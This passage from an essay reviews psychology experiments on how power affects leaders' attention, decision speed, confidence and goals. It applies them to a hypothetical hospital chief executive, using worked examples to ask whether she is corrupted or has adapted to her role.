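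Comparing the digit study with the court experiment is also risky, because they differed in more than the relevance of the extra work. Reading and answering six memos takes much longer than remembering some digits, and it fills the mind with other names and facts. A fairer test would give one group six memos about their own court and another group six equally long memos about somebody else's, with the same number of correspondents. All the participants were also students who held their roles for an afternoon. They had no career to protect and had not spent two years watching people comply, so the slow change Kipnis described had no time to happen. Kipnis's own supervisors were students on a short task too. Sturm and Antonakis warn that participants in much of this research may have behaved as they thought the experimenters wanted.

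### What individuation leaves out

The studies by Goodwin's group and by Overbeck and Park contradict each other less than they seem to. Overbeck and Park gave their participants no social category, such as ethnicity, to judge by. A powerful person might tell four strangers apart very well and still rely on a stereotype when one is available. The measures also differed, with Goodwin's group mostly looking at attention to stereotypes and Overbeck and Park at memory for individuals.

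A second meta-analysis is consistent with Overbeck and Park's first two experiments. Schmid Mast and colleagues report that power had no overall effect on how accurately people judged others' feelings and characters, but that powerful people remembered more information about others. They add that powerful people may remember this information in order to use it. A politician who remembers the names of every donor's children, for example, sees the donors as individuals but may do so to raise money.

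Knowing somebody as an individual does not guarantee fair treatment either. Overbeck and Park discuss the case of Ann Hopkins, who sued the accounting firm Price Waterhouse. Her superiors knew how she dressed and dealt with people, and held it against her because they did not find it feminine enough. In another case, a welder sued Jacksonville Shipyards over a workplace hostile to women, and the bosses apparently did fail to see the women as individuals. A leader's values could have gone wrong in either case. So finding out whether the chief executive still knows her staff would not prove either the surgeon or the finance director right about corruption.

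Overbeck and Park suggest that how well leaders know their subordinates depends on what the organisation needs from its leaders. They expect bosses to know their staff well in schools, law firms and other places where the work depends on particular people, and less well in factories that treat workers as interchangeable. In *Powerful perceivers, powerless objects* (2006), they extended the idea to people-centred and product-centred goals, and described powerful people's attention as flexible. That fits Guinote's argument that powerful people attend closely to others when it serves their goals. UConn gives the example of a boss who needs to know which member of staff is not doing her share of the work.

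A hospital group's work depends on particular nurses and doctors, but its chief executive answers for the number of operations and the length of queues. If her attention follows her goals, a board that judges her only by waiting times should expect her to know a lot about queues and little about individual nurses, and the board would be partly responsible. But attention that follows goals is also compatible with corruption, because it would follow a selfish goal just as readily.

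### An attention budget

A simple budget makes the finance director's argument about time more exact and shows what could count against it. Suppose the chief executive sets aside 600 minutes a week to review how individual staff are getting on, and each review takes 20 minutes. She can then do 30 reviews a week. On her old ward, she could review all ten people in 200 minutes, with 400 to spare. With 300 people, she can review only one in ten. More generally, if she has *T* minutes, each review takes *c* minutes and there are *n* people, the share she can review is *T*/(*c* × *n*), or everybody if that is more than 1.

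With up to 30 people, she can fit in an extra review without taking time from anyone else's. Above 30, each review she gives one person means that another goes without. She could give all 300 people two minutes each, but that is too short to find out why a nurse has started making mistakes. So even if she cared about her staff exactly as much as before, as chief executive she would leave 270 of them unreviewed in any given week.

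A chief executive who had stopped caring might leave the same number unreviewed. Both readings predict that the average member of staff gets less of her attention, so the surgeon's complaint that she no longer knows people does little to show which is right. The readings differ about who gets the 30 reviews. We would expect them to go where they would do the most good if she has adapted to the role, but to people who are useful to her if power has corrupted her in the way the surgeon suspects.

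For example, 60 of the 300 might badly need a review, because they are new to their posts or work on wards where complaints are rising. Sixty might be able to help her career, because they run profitable departments or are friends of board members, and 20 of these might also be among those in need. If she spread her 30 reviews evenly over those in need, about ten would go to people who were also useful to her and 20 to people who were not. If she spread them evenly over those who were useful, about ten would go to people in need and 20 to people who were doing fine. The two patterns would differ in about 20 of the 30 reviews, and an observer could tell them apart only by looking at those 20.

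A real observer would have a harder time. He would need to know who was in need, which the chief executive might honestly dispute, and to distinguish people who are useful to her from people who are useful to the hospital. If she spends an hour with the head of the most profitable department, she may be cultivating an ally or protecting the income that pays for an unprofitable children's ward.

Reviews by other people count too. Suppose 30 of the 300 are team leaders, each with nine people. She can review all 30 leaders in her 600 minutes, and each leader can review a team in 180. Everyone then gets a weekly review, though 270 people never get one from her. A leader who only wanted to avoid her staff might announce the same arrangement, so whether she checks that the reviews happen is better evidence about her values than how many names she knows.

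Some research hints that powerful people's attention to others depends on their own interests and on how they understand power. Schmid Mast and colleagues report that people who hold power illegitimately recognise anger in others faster than legitimate power holders do, perhaps because an angry subordinate threatens their position. People whose dominance is empathic and responsible judge others more accurately. Those whose dominance is egoistic and aggressive tended to be less accurate, though that result was not statistically reliable. The reviewers conclude that leaders who understand power as a responsibility see others more accurately than leaders who understand it as an opportunity. Because the findings on dominance concern personality, they may reflect the values people bring to power rather than an effect of power.

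According to the same review, leaders who read emotions well also have more satisfied subordinates and get better ratings from their own superiors. A chief executive motivated only by ambition would therefore have some reason to notice how her staff feel, at least those whose dissatisfaction her superiors would hear about.

### When fairness requires knowing less

The budget treats every review that a member of staff misses as a loss. For some decisions, though, an impartial leader should see people less as individuals even if she has plenty of time. In the e-mails from the courtroom experiment, for example, an attorney's car accident may be a good reason for a judge to postpone a hearing, but his past on the amateur golf circuit is not. A judge who also played golf would do better to forget it. The judges' advantage in recall was large for relevant details (5.34 against 2.55) and small and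 unreliable for irrelevant ones. But they were better at matching both kinds of detail to the right person, so power did not simply filter out what a fair judge should ignore.

The chief executive might face the same problem when six ward managers all ask for one available nurse. She has known one of them for ten years, and knows that he is exhausted and that his marriage is in trouble. She knows the other five only from their staffing figures. His request will seem more urgent to her because she can picture what a refusal would do to him. She could make the comparison fair by learning as much about the other five. But that would take at least 20 minutes each, and the nurse's posting would then depend partly on whose home life was hardest. Or she could decide from the same few facts about every ward, such as the number of patients and how ill they are. If she did, her old colleague might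 well say that she had stopped seeing him as a person, even though she had treated him as fairly as the other five.

This defence covers only the details that should not affect the decision. If one ward has many patients with dementia who need help to eat, a chief executive who ignored that to treat all wards alike would be unfair. Impartiality does not justify stereotyping either. In the internship experiment, the participants who dwelt on details that fitted a stereotype of Hispanic people paid less attention to the applicants as individuals, but they replaced individual facts with something even less relevant to who should get the job.

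## Deciding faster

The finance director thinks the chief executive makes decisions in five minutes because she gets so many requests. Some psychologists would expect her to decide faster even if she got very few, because they think power itself makes people more inclined to act.

### Approach and inhibition

*Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, by Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, sets out the best-known theory of why this might happen. Powerful people enjoy more rewards and freedom, while powerless people face more threats, punishments and constraints. According to the theory, rewards and freedom activate the approach system, which motivates people to pursue what they want. Threats activate the inhibition system, which Guinote describes as an alarm that interrupts what people are doing and puts them on their guard.

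An active approach system should improve people's mood, draw their attention to possible rewards, let them rely on automatic thinking and make them less restrained. An active inhibition system should make people gloomier, more alert to threats and to other people's interests, and more controlled in how they think and behave. For example, a ward manager who wants to move a nurse to night shifts may first consider who will be upset and whether her boss will back her. The chief executive has less to fear from anyone's anger, so she thinks about the empty shift and gives the order.

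According to this theory, she decides faster because she faces fewer threats, whereas the finance director believes it is because more people are waiting. Both could be right, but only the theory implies that she would still decide quickly on a day when nobody was waiting.

Faster decisions are not necessarily worse. Someone who hesitates to protect herself from her boss's punishment may take longer than the decision deserves. If the chief executive took a week over the rota partly because ten angry nurses could have made her life miserable, losing that fear may have improved her judgement, but it may also have removed her main reason for listening to them.

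Guinote accepts the theory's claim that power activates approach, but doubts that powerful people are mainly after pleasure. She cites a study of monkeys that had similar levels of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation, while they lived alone. Once they lived in groups, the dominant monkeys had more dopamine, but the subordinate ones took more cocaine when they had the chance. She also says the evidence that power improves mood is mixed. So if the chief executive acts more readily than she used to, we can't safely infer that she is enjoying herself.

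### Blackjack, a fan and a shared fund

The standard evidence that power leads to action is three experiments in *From Power to Action* (Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, 2003). In the first, 32 students and university staff expected to build a Lego model together. The researchers assigned roles at random but told the managers that a questionnaire had shown they were best suited to the job. Managers would direct the work, evaluate the builders and divide a $15 bonus. Before the building began, everyone played one hand of blackjack on a computer, supposedly for a different study. They held 16 points while the dealer was showing a 10, and had to decide whether to take another card, which would lose them the hand if it took them over 21.

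Twelve of the 13 managers took a card, compared with 11 of the 19 subordinates. The researchers later gave the same hand to 17 people with no role, and 59 per cent took a card, almost the same share as among the subordinates. This suggests that power made the managers readier to act, and that being a subordinate did not hold people back. But if the managers had behaved like subordinates, seven or eight of them would have taken a card, so the effect is a difference of only four or five people.

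Taking a card was also the better choice. A player with 16 against a 10 will usually lose, but taking a card improves the odds, and more than two thirds of professional players don't take one. One explanation is that players expect to regret going over 21 more than losing to a better hand. If power reduced that fear, the managers' readiness to act made them better players. To find out whether power makes people act when they shouldn't, researchers would have to deal them 19 points and see whether they still took a card.

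The researchers considered two other explanations for this result. Managers might have felt that their position required them to act, or they might have been too busy planning the Lego task to think about the cards. In the next two experiments, the researchers therefore used power priming, which makes people feel powerful without giving them any power or role. Some participants wrote about a time when they had power over somebody, and others about a time when somebody had power over them.

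In the second experiment, participants then sat at a desk where a fan was blowing in their faces, and nobody told them whether they could touch it. Those who had written about having power had also divided lottery tickets between themselves and another person, which gave them a little real power. Of this group, 69 per cent moved the fan, switched it off or otherwise stopped it from blowing on them, compared with 42 per cent of the others. Switching off the fan harmed nobody, though the surgeon might see it as a small case of a leader suiting herself.

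The third experiment gives him less support. In it, 155 business students could take up to ten points from a common fund, or give up to ten of their own points to one, in each of two rounds. With taking and giving combined, students who had written about having power took or gave more than the rest. They gave an average of 5.38 points, compared with 4.14 for students who had written about their previous day and 3.84 for those who had written about being under someone's power. They also took slightly more (7.20, compared with 6.70 and 6.33), but that difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that power made people more generous than that it made them greedier.

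None of these experiments measured how long people took to decide. A manager could have thought for a minute before taking a card in blackjack. The experiments do show that people who had power, or remembered having it, remained readier to act in situations where that power was irrelevant. This counts against the finance director's argument, because managing a Lego project gives nobody a reason to be bolder at cards.

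Galinsky and colleagues suggest that people may learn to connect power with action because others expect and reward action from those in charge. Guinote reports a survey of British MPs that is consistent with this. Three in four of them thought that what a Prime Minister needs most is decisiveness, while 32 per cent considered honesty important. A chief executive who had learned this connection might decide quickly out of habit, without caring any less about her staff. But if she decided quickly only to look like a leader, she would be putting her reputation ahead of making a good decision.

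### Faster without more mistakes

In *A Powerful Vision*, Guinote, Reese and Wilkinson (2009) measured how quickly people found shapes on a screen. They first asked 40 undergraduates to imagine being either the managing director of a marketing company or one of its employees, and to spend seven minutes describing a typical day. The students then did an easy search and a hard one. In the easy search, they looked for a vertical bar, which stands out at once among horizontal ones. In the hard search, they looked for an upside-down T among Ts turned in various directions.

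Students who had imagined being the director took an average of 1,859 milliseconds in the hard search, and those who had imagined being an employee took 2,087. In the easy search the two groups were about equally fast. Both groups got more than 90 per cent of their answers right, with no reliable difference in accuracy.

The directors moved their attention from one T to the next no faster than the employees, so they seem to have saved time before or after that part of the search, for instance in getting started or settling on an answer. Their advantage was largest when the upside-down T was missing, which Guinote and colleagues attribute to people's tendency to check again in case they have overlooked it. The employees may therefore have checked more without becoming more accurate.

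That would be a small example of deliberation that took time and brought no benefit. But the researchers had no neutral group, so feeling powerless may have slowed some students down, rather than feeling powerful speeding others up. In a third experiment, with different symbols and 34 participants, the two groups did not differ in overall speed. The students also faced no consequences for mistakes, whereas a chief executive who overlooked a dangerous ward would be accountable to patients.

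### Confidence and its price

Power can also make people decide faster by making them too sure of themselves. *Power and overconfident decision making* (2012), by Nathanael Fast and three colleagues, reports five experiments on this effect. *Does power cloud one's ability to make good decisions?* (2012), a University of Southern California account of the research, describes two of them. In one, participants recalled having or lacking power over others, answered six factual questions, set bounds on how well they thought they had done, and bet money on their accuracy. Those who recalled having power lost money, while those who recalled lacking it bet more cautiously and lost none.

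In the other, the researchers gave participants high- or low-power roles and a supposed test of leadership aptitude, then assigned them false scores at random. Powerful participants again lost more money betting on trivia questions, except those whose low scores had made them doubt their competence. These losses matter for the dispute about the chief executive because people who bet too much of their own money are overestimating how much they know, not acting selfishly.

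More recent work supports the link between power and overconfidence, though less firmly. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) asked 163 people, mostly students, to imagine either choosing a flatmate or applying for a room in an unattractive flat. Participants then rated how well they understood either devices or everyday procedures, such as cooking pasta or tying a tie, and wrote explanations for five judges to score. For the procedures, those choosing a flatmate rated their understanding at 4.43 on a seven-point scale, while the judges scored their explanations at 3.88. Those applying for a room rated their understanding at 4.24, and the judges scored their explanations at 4.20.

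The gap between self-rating and score was clearly larger for the powerful group, partly because they rated themselves higher and partly because their explanations were worse, perhaps because they tried less hard. Körner and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, which makes a chance result more likely. In their second study, with 202 people, power had no effect on a related illusion, in which people think they understand how a zip or a toilet works until they have to explain it.

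Overconfidence would also make a leader consult less. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies in which people with more power took less advice because they were more confident in their own judgement. The researchers also tested whether powerful people took less advice because they were worse at seeing things from another person's perspective, but this did not explain the result. So if the chief executive has stopped consulting the nurses about rotas, she may respect them as much as ever but feel sure she knows the answer.

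### When a quick decision is the right one

Whether the chief executive should decide quickly depends on what she would gain by waiting. Suppose a ward asks her for a second night nurse. If she answers at once, she has a 10 per cent chance of making a mistake that does 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 10 units. If she spends a day asking questions, the chance falls to 6 per cent and the expected harm to 6 units. The delay itself does 3 units of harm, because the ward has to manage for another day without an answer. She should still deliberate, because doing so prevents 4 units of expected harm.

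The number of people who depend on the head of a hospital group isn't in itself a reason for her to decide faster, because it increases the benefit of deliberating and the harm from delay in the same proportion. Suppose deliberating would gain 4 units and the delay would lose 3. If the decision affected 1,000 times as many people, the gain would be 4,000 and the loss 3,000, so she should still deliberate. If the delay mainly took up an hour of her own time, which doesn't grow with the number of people affected, larger stakes would be a reason to go more slowly.

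A queue of other requests, however, adds to the loss from delay. If 20 are waiting and each loses 0.1 units while she deliberates about this one, the total loss rises by 2 to 5, and she should decide at once. With ten waiting, the total would be 4, and either choice would be equally good. With fewer than ten, she should take the day.

In general, deliberating is worthwhile for a leader when (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *D* + *W*. Here *p* is the chance of a mistake if she decides at once, *q* is the chance if she deliberates, *L* is the harm a mistake would do, *D* is the harm the delay does to the people the decision affects, and *W* is the harm it does to everyone else who is waiting.

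The finance director's argument therefore works for routine requests but not for every decision a busy leader makes. If the chief executive were deciding whether to close a hospital, with 1,000 times as much at stake as in the nurse's case, 20 small requests would raise the loss from delay only from 3,000 to 3,002. She ought to let the small requests wait or let somebody else decide them.

### Telling the explanations apart

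A leader can reach the same quick decision for a bad reason. Imagine two other chief executives who face the same request and the same queue. One is overconfident and believes she has only a 5 per cent chance of making a mistake, or 3 per cent if she deliberates. The other is careless. She knows the true chances but gives the harm a mistake would do to nurses half its proper weight, while counting delay in full because it shows up in her waiting times. Both therefore put the gain from deliberating at 2 units instead of 4.

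All three chief executives decide immediately when 20 requests are waiting. The table compares what they do when the queue clears and when a mistake would do twice as much harm because nobody could reverse it.

| Situation | Cost of delay | Adapted leader | Overconfident leader | Careless leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request, 20 waiting | 5 | Sees a gain of 4, decides now | Sees a gain of 2, decides now | Sees a gain of 2, decides now |
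| Ordinary request, none waiting | 3 | Sees a gain of 4, deliberates | Sees a gain of 2, decides now | Sees a gain of 2, decides now |
| Irreversible decision, 20 waiting | 5 | Sees a gain of 8, deliberates | Sees a gain of 4, decides now | Sees a gain of 4, decides now |

A leader who has adapted to the role slows down when nobody else is waiting for a decision or when she can't undo the one she is making. She should also slow down for unusual decisions, because her first guess is more likely to be wrong and asking questions will help more. A leader who decides quickly out of overconfidence or lack of restraint needs a stronger reason to slow down. She tends to keep deciding quickly in each of these cases, but she would also deliberate if the decision were irreversible and nobody else were waiting.

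Some overconfident leaders might not recognise that a decision is irreversible. In *Illusory Control*, Fast, Gruenfeld and colleagues (2008) found in three experiments that power led people to think they could control outcomes that were beyond their reach. A chief executive with this illusion might close a ward, believing she could reopen it next year, even though its nurses would have found other jobs by then.

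The board could distinguish the overconfident leader from the careless one by showing both that one in ten of their quick decisions had gone wrong. The careless leader would already know this, but it would be news to the overconfident leader, who should then start to deliberate. The experiment with false leadership scores gives some reason to expect that change, because powerful people stopped overbetting once they doubted their competence. The overconfident leader is honestly mistaken about what her role needs, at least until she ignores the board's figures. The careless leader is corrupt if power made her care less about nurses, but if she never cared more, power only revealed how little she cared.

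Failing the test doesn't prove that something is wrong. After 500 staffing requests, the chief executive may judge them so well that only 6 per cent of her quick answers are wrong, and deliberation would reduce that to 5 per cent. She would then be right to answer at once even if nobody else were waiting. Her record of mistakes would show whether she had become more skilled or only more confident. She might also be keeping up a habit from a busier period, such as the winter flu outbreak.

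Passing the test is weaker evidence than it seems, because an ambitious leader would also slow down for any irreversible decision that could end her career. A better test is how long she takes over decisions that are irreversible for her staff but that the board will never hear about, such as refusing a nurse the year's only training place. She may also have caused the queue. If 20 requests are waiting because she won't let ward managers decide anything, her speed is a sensible response to a problem she created, and the surgeon could fairly ask why she wants to make every decision.

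### Evidence from leaders at work

Experiments with students cannot show how leaders respond to a queue of requests when none of the participants has one. Evidence from real leaders is more relevant, but it does not separate corruption from rational adaptation either. The studies by See and colleagues, which included both field data and experiments, link power to confidence and to taking less advice. In one of the four studies, more powerful participants were also less accurate. But ignoring advice is only one way to save time, and a leader with 20 requests waiting might take less advice because she needed to decide quickly, even if she also felt confident.

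Galinsky and colleagues cite research on US Supreme Court justices. Chief justices, and justices in a unanimous group, reasoned about policy more single-mindedly than justices in a majority that faced vocal dissent, who were more likely to weigh the arguments on both sides. The researchers treat this as a sign that power reduces deliberation. But a justice whose colleagues all agree has fewer objections to answer, and the case may have been easier.

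Guinote's review concludes that people in authority often sacrifice accuracy for decisiveness, relying on gut feelings and other shortcuts. She also reports that acting early can help, since powerful negotiators often make the first offer and get better deals because the bargaining starts from their figure. Power seems to improve performance most when people are under pressure and the stakes are high. But powerful people who work together on committees often come into conflict and perform worse.

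A leader's results would not show whether she had adapted to her role or become corrupt. A careless chief executive might do well for years because most requests are simple, while a conscientious one might inherit a group in crisis and get many decisions wrong. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know how many requests were waiting when each of them made a decision, how long she took, whether anyone could reverse it, and who was harmed if it was wrong. A hospital group could collect most of this from its own staffing records.

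## Focusing on goals, and whose goals they are

The surgeon also criticizes the chief executive for constantly talking about waiting times, bed occupancy and savings. The finance director would call that concentration. His view is partly supported by Guinote's situated focus theory, in which power frees people to concentrate on what matters most in a situation.

The theory describes how powerful people pursue their goals, whatever those goals are. A hospital chief executive who wanted to treat more patients and one who wanted a bigger bonus could both become single-minded about waiting times. We would have to know why each wanted shorter waits to judge whether either was corrupt, because we couldn't tell from their focus alone.

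### One goal at a time

In an experiment described in *Power as Active Self* (Guinote and Chen, 2018), Cai and Guinote gave people a powerful or powerless role and three tasks: simple maths, geometry and naming pictures. Participants could do the tasks however they liked, and the researchers secretly counted how often they switched. Powerless participants preferred to move back and forth between tasks, while powerful ones did one task at a time.

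In an earlier experiment, Guinote asked people to describe either a working day or a day of leisure, then gave them information about both work and social life. Powerful participants paid more attention than powerless ones to work information if they had described a working day, and to social information if they had described a day of leisure. So power made them follow the goal of the day more closely, rather than making them keener on work in general.

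Such concentration can make people too optimistic about deadlines. Weick and Guinote gave some students a say over regulations that would supposedly affect other students, then asked all the participants when they would hand in coursework due in two weeks. Students with power were more likely than the rest to underestimate how long the work would take, because they thought about finishing it and overlooked what might get in the way. For the same reason, the chief executive could mislead the board without being dishonest by promising to clear the queue for hip operations by March.

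Guinote also cites evidence that power does not necessarily change how important people's goals are to them. If that is true of leaders, the chief executive may think less about her junior doctors but still care about them as much as before. Her response to a reminder would help to show whether she does. Suppose a ward manager told her that the savings plan had left patients with dementia without help at mealtimes. If she changed the plan, she had probably just overlooked the patients, but focusing on her goal would be a poor excuse for keeping the plan without looking into the problem.

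Most of these findings come from Guinote and her co-authors, and from tasks that people finish in a single session, so they can't show whether a leader who ignores something for two years stops caring about it.

### The active self

Guinote and Chen extend the theory by arguing that power magnifies the "active self", the part of a person's self-image that is on her mind at the time. The chief executive is both a doctor and a manager. If Guinote and Chen are right, power could make her tougher in a budget meeting and kinder at a bedside than she was when she ran a ward.

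Some values and goals are active most of the time because people use them often. A task, an e-mail or a bodily state can activate others for a while. For example, in what participants thought was a taste test, how much powerful people ate depended on how hungry they were, but hunger did not predict how much powerless people ate.

Guinote, Weick and Cai tested both kinds of influence in 2012. In an economic game, power made people's choices between cooperating and competing depend more on whether they were usually considerate or selfish. But when the researchers first prompted people to think in the opposite way, for instance by getting considerate people to think selfishly, powerful and powerless participants no longer differed.

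Guinote and Chen use this account to explain why power so often leads to selfish conduct. They believe most people look after themselves by default, so power makes many of them more self-serving by magnifying what is already there. If that is what happened to the chief executive, power revealed her values rather than corrupting them. But a goal that comes from the situation can also lead someone away from values she still holds. If the chief executive cares about patients but spends a whole quarter pursuing a savings figure at their expense, she has departed from her values, and the surgeon could reasonably call that corruption.

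The account is also easy to fit to any result after the fact. Whether a powerful person is generous or greedy, one can say that a matching goal was active. The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers measured people's values or prompted a goal themselves. An observer at the hospital group can do neither, and would have to guess the chief executive's active goal from the same conduct it is meant to explain.

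### What people think power is for

People come to powerful jobs with different ideas about power. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), in *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power*, compared people with a communal orientation, who put the needs of those close to them first, with people with an exchange orientation, who expect favours to balance out. They predicted that communal people would connect power with social responsibility and exchange-oriented people with self-interest. In one study they used words to bring power to mind without participants noticing, and in two more they used cues in the surroundings. Power made communal people behave more responsibly and exchange-oriented people behave more selfishly.

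Someone can have an exchange orientation without being selfish. A nurse who covers a colleague's shift and expects him to cover hers next week is being fair. But if she connects power with personal gain, she might become a selfish manager, even though nobody on the ward had ever seen her behave selfishly. It would then be hard to say whether power had changed her or revealed what she was already like. Chen and colleagues would say that she already made that connection before she had any power, but the job would still be partly responsible if it first gave her a reason to act on it.

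Guinote reports that DeCelles and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2012 for moral identity, which is how important being moral is to a person's self-image. She also cites a study of 73 organisations, in which chief executives who cared about other people and about their obligations were more likely to lead ethically. Their management was also more effective and their followers more optimistic. The study did not compare the executives before and after they rose to the top, so it cannot show how power affected them.

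Sassenberg and colleagues describe the difference in terms of beliefs about power. As Guinote and Chen explain, some people see power as a responsibility and think about how their actions will affect others, while some see it as an opportunity and think about their own goals. These beliefs depend partly on culture. Guinote reports that collectivist cultures tend to connect power with responsibility, and individualist cultures with opportunities for oneself.

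The way the chief executive ran her ward is an uncertain guide to what she valued at the time. Guinote and Chen point out that people with a strong desire for power may put the group first until they get it and then turn to their own interests, so her kindness on the ward could have been a way to win promotion.

### Growing into the job

The role itself can also supply a leader's goals. Joshi and Fast (2013), in *I Am My (High-Power) Role*, tested whether people identify more with a role that gives them power, that is, whether they come to see its goals and values as part of who they are. In a pilot study, 68 students rated 14 roles, from receptionist to professor. They found it easier to see themselves in the roles they thought had more power, especially if they strongly desired power.

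In the first experiment, 98 students worked in pairs on an essay about the BP oil spill, one as the teacher and the other as the student. The day's three best essays would earn $25, and the researchers gave either the teacher or the student the power to evaluate the other and divide the money. Teachers with this power later rated their identification with teaching at 5.26 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.34 for teachers without it.

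All the participants were students in real life, so the researchers also timed how quickly they accepted or rejected words as descriptions of themselves. Those who had played students with power accepted words such as "pupil" in 0.80 seconds, compared with 1.02 seconds for those who had played students without power. Powerless teachers rejected words such as "educator" in 0.87 seconds, while powerful teachers took 1.08 seconds and those who had played students took almost as long. The powerless teachers were the unusual group, perhaps because they wanted nothing to do with a role that gave a student power over them. The difference between the two groups of teachers is therefore only weak evidence that the powerful ones had begun to see themselves as teachers.

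The second experiment is more relevant to the hospital. Joshi and Fast asked 145 students to imagine being a human resources manager, some with power over their co-workers and others taking instructions. They also told half the students that the job called for warmth, including compassion and understanding, and the other half that it called for competence, including analytical ability and assertiveness. Students with power identified more with the job under both descriptions. Everybody then tried to recognise the emotions in photographs of faces. The table shows their average scores.

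| What the job called for | Managers with power | Managers without power |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 20.19 | 19.26 |
| Competence | 19.45 | 20.74 |

Managers with power were worse at recognising emotions than managers without it when the job called for competence, and slightly better when it called for warmth, although the second difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The differences are only about a point, and the best scores came from managers without power whose job called for competence. Still, power's effect on people's attention to others depended on how the job was described, which is hard to explain if power simply makes people indifferent.

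In a third experiment, with 115 students, those who recalled having power over a friend or relative described themselves more in terms of close relationships. Those who recalled having power in a group described themselves more in terms of the groups they belonged to.

Joshi and Fast conclude that powerful people absorb the demands of their role into their own goals and values. If so, the chief executive may sincerely hold her new priorities. That would be a change in values rather than role adaptation, but it would not be corruption if the legitimate purpose of her job called for the change.

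The danger is that people may identify with a bad description of a job as readily as with a good one. If the board tells the chief executive that her job is to save money, she may come to care about saving money for itself. The experiments do not show how deep such a change goes, since participants held their roles for one session at most. It would help to know what real leaders care about after they leave. If the chief executive retires and still worries about the group's savings, the job has changed her values, but if she goes back to worrying about nurses, she probably adopted the job's priorities only while she held it.

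### More power, more for oneself

Sturm and Antonakis observe that power usually makes people feel entitled, though its effects are not always negative. Some of the clearest evidence for the surgeon's side comes from five-year-olds. Guinote and her colleagues found that high-ranking children gave fewer stickers to a child in need than low-ranking children did. This was true whether the children were naturally dominant or the researchers had assigned their rank, so selfish children rising to the top cannot be the whole explanation. The finance director's usual defence does not work here, because the children had no queue of requests and no duty to keep their stickers.

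Experiments with leaders give a more mixed picture. According to Guinote and Chen, Bendahan and colleagues found in 2015 that leaders in an experimental game made the most corrupt and antisocial decisions when they had both more power and higher testosterone. Wisse and Rus found in 2012 that leaders who saw themselves as very independent behaved more selfishly, particularly when their role gave them a lot of power. Leaders who saw themselves as members of a group behaved less selfishly the more power they had. So giving more power to all the managers in a hospital group could make some more selfish and others less so, and neither change would show in the average.

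Guinote and Chen also cite the common-fund experiment by Galinsky and colleagues as a sign that power makes people greedier when a task involves taking, although the experiment provided stronger evidence of generosity.

Self-serving leaders may not realise that they are being selfish. Guinote explains that powerful people often contribute more to a group, feel that they deserve more, and so fail to notice when they break principles of fairness. How subordinates respond can make leaders more or less selfish. In a game with several rounds, Oc and colleagues had participants divide resources between themselves and others, and those with power favoured themselves more. Candid feedback from the recipients made the divisions fairer, whereas compliant feedback made them more selfish. If ward managers thank the chief executive for cutting their staff, she may cut more next year.

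### Following the situation or ignoring it

Researchers disagree about how much the situation influences powerful people. Galinsky and colleagues argued in 2008 that power weakens this influence. Guinote reports that powerful people in their experiments conformed less to others' opinions and invented more original product names. But in the experiments on working days and human resources managers, powerful people followed the situation more closely than powerless people did.

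Joshi and Fast describe how Guinote, Weick and Cai try to reconcile these findings. They suggest that the situation is most likely to influence powerful people when its demands are clear, and that powerful people follow their own dispositions when nothing in the situation stands out. A chief executive who had to cut 5 per cent from her budget by April would therefore behave much like anyone else in her position, but one who was free to set her own priorities would show more of her own character.

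The 2012 game supports part of this. Once the researchers had prompted participants with an opposing outlook, power no longer made them follow their usual values. But the powerful participants did not follow the prompt more than the powerless ones did, because the two influences cancelled out. The experiment on working days is better evidence that powerful people sometimes follow the situation more closely than others do.

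But clarity cannot be the whole explanation, because powerful people conform less to other people's opinions even when those opinions are clear. It may matter more whether something affects the leader's own goal. A chief executive who wants shorter waits might ignore what all her colleagues think of her manner but react within the hour when the queue for scans doubles. That would fit situated focus theory.

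"Clear" also needs a definition that does not depend on what powerful people then do. Otherwise, whenever they ignored a demand, a defender of the reconciliation could say the demand had not been clear enough. Researchers could avoid this by asking people without power, before the experiment begins, to rate how clear the demands are.

Joshi and Fast have an additional explanation. If powerful people take the expectations of their role as their own, they can follow them closely and still feel they are being themselves. The chief executive could sincerely say that nobody tells her what to do, while pursuing exactly the targets the board set.

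### From the purpose to the target

If clear demands steer powerful people, a hospital group could improve its leaders' conduct by making their duties clear. But the clearest demand is often not the most important one. An instruction to treat patients well leaves a great deal open, whereas a chief executive can check every morning how many patients have waited more than 18 weeks. Anyone can let a number like this replace what they originally cared about, which Nguyen calls value capture. Powerful people may be especially prone to it because, according to situated focus theory, they attend more selectively to whichever goal is active.

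Guinote reports that business managers in 15 countries ranked the growth of the business as their most important goal, followed by its continuity. She takes this as a sign that powerful people prioritize the goals of their role. She may be right, but growth is only one measure of whether a business is doing what it should.

Guinote also says that managers often focus too narrowly on targets, especially profit, and neglect their employees' needs. She cites an estimate that up to two thirds of employees consider their immediate supervisor the strongest source of stress at work. She adds that neglecting employees markedly reduces profit. That weakens the finance director's case, because a leader who ignores her staff to meet a target may miss it. Still, a manager who doesn't know this could be honestly mistaken about what her role needs.

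An invented case shows how a hospital's purpose and its target can conflict. Three patients are waiting for one free place on Friday's operating list. The first is in severe pain and has waited 20 weeks, so the hospital has already missed its 18-week target for him. The second is in mild pain and will reach 18 weeks on Saturday. The third is also in mild pain and has waited only six weeks, but is married to a board member.

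A chief executive who cared most about relieving suffering would choose the first patient. One who cared only about the target would choose the second, because the hospital has already missed the target for the first but can still meet it for the second. One who wanted above all to keep her job might choose the third. In most weeks, the patient in the most pain would also be the closest to the limit, so all three leaders could make the same choice and nobody would see that their goals differed.

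The second choice doesn't always mean that the target has replaced the purpose. The 18-week limit may be a promise the hospital has made to every patient, and keeping it for the second patient may be a matter of fairness. The third choice is harder to defend, though the chief executive could say she needs the board's support to get anything done.

Guinote thinks people in authority need to maintain a suitable level of power to do their jobs. This becomes a problem when they protect their position at the expense of the work it exists for, which they are more likely to do if they feel threatened. Guinote and Chen report that Maner and Mead found in 2010 that leaders with a strong desire to dominate put their own goals before the group's when the hierarchy was unstable, although the arrival of a rival group could override this tendency. Other studies found that people in authority who doubted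 their control or competence were more coercive or aggressive.

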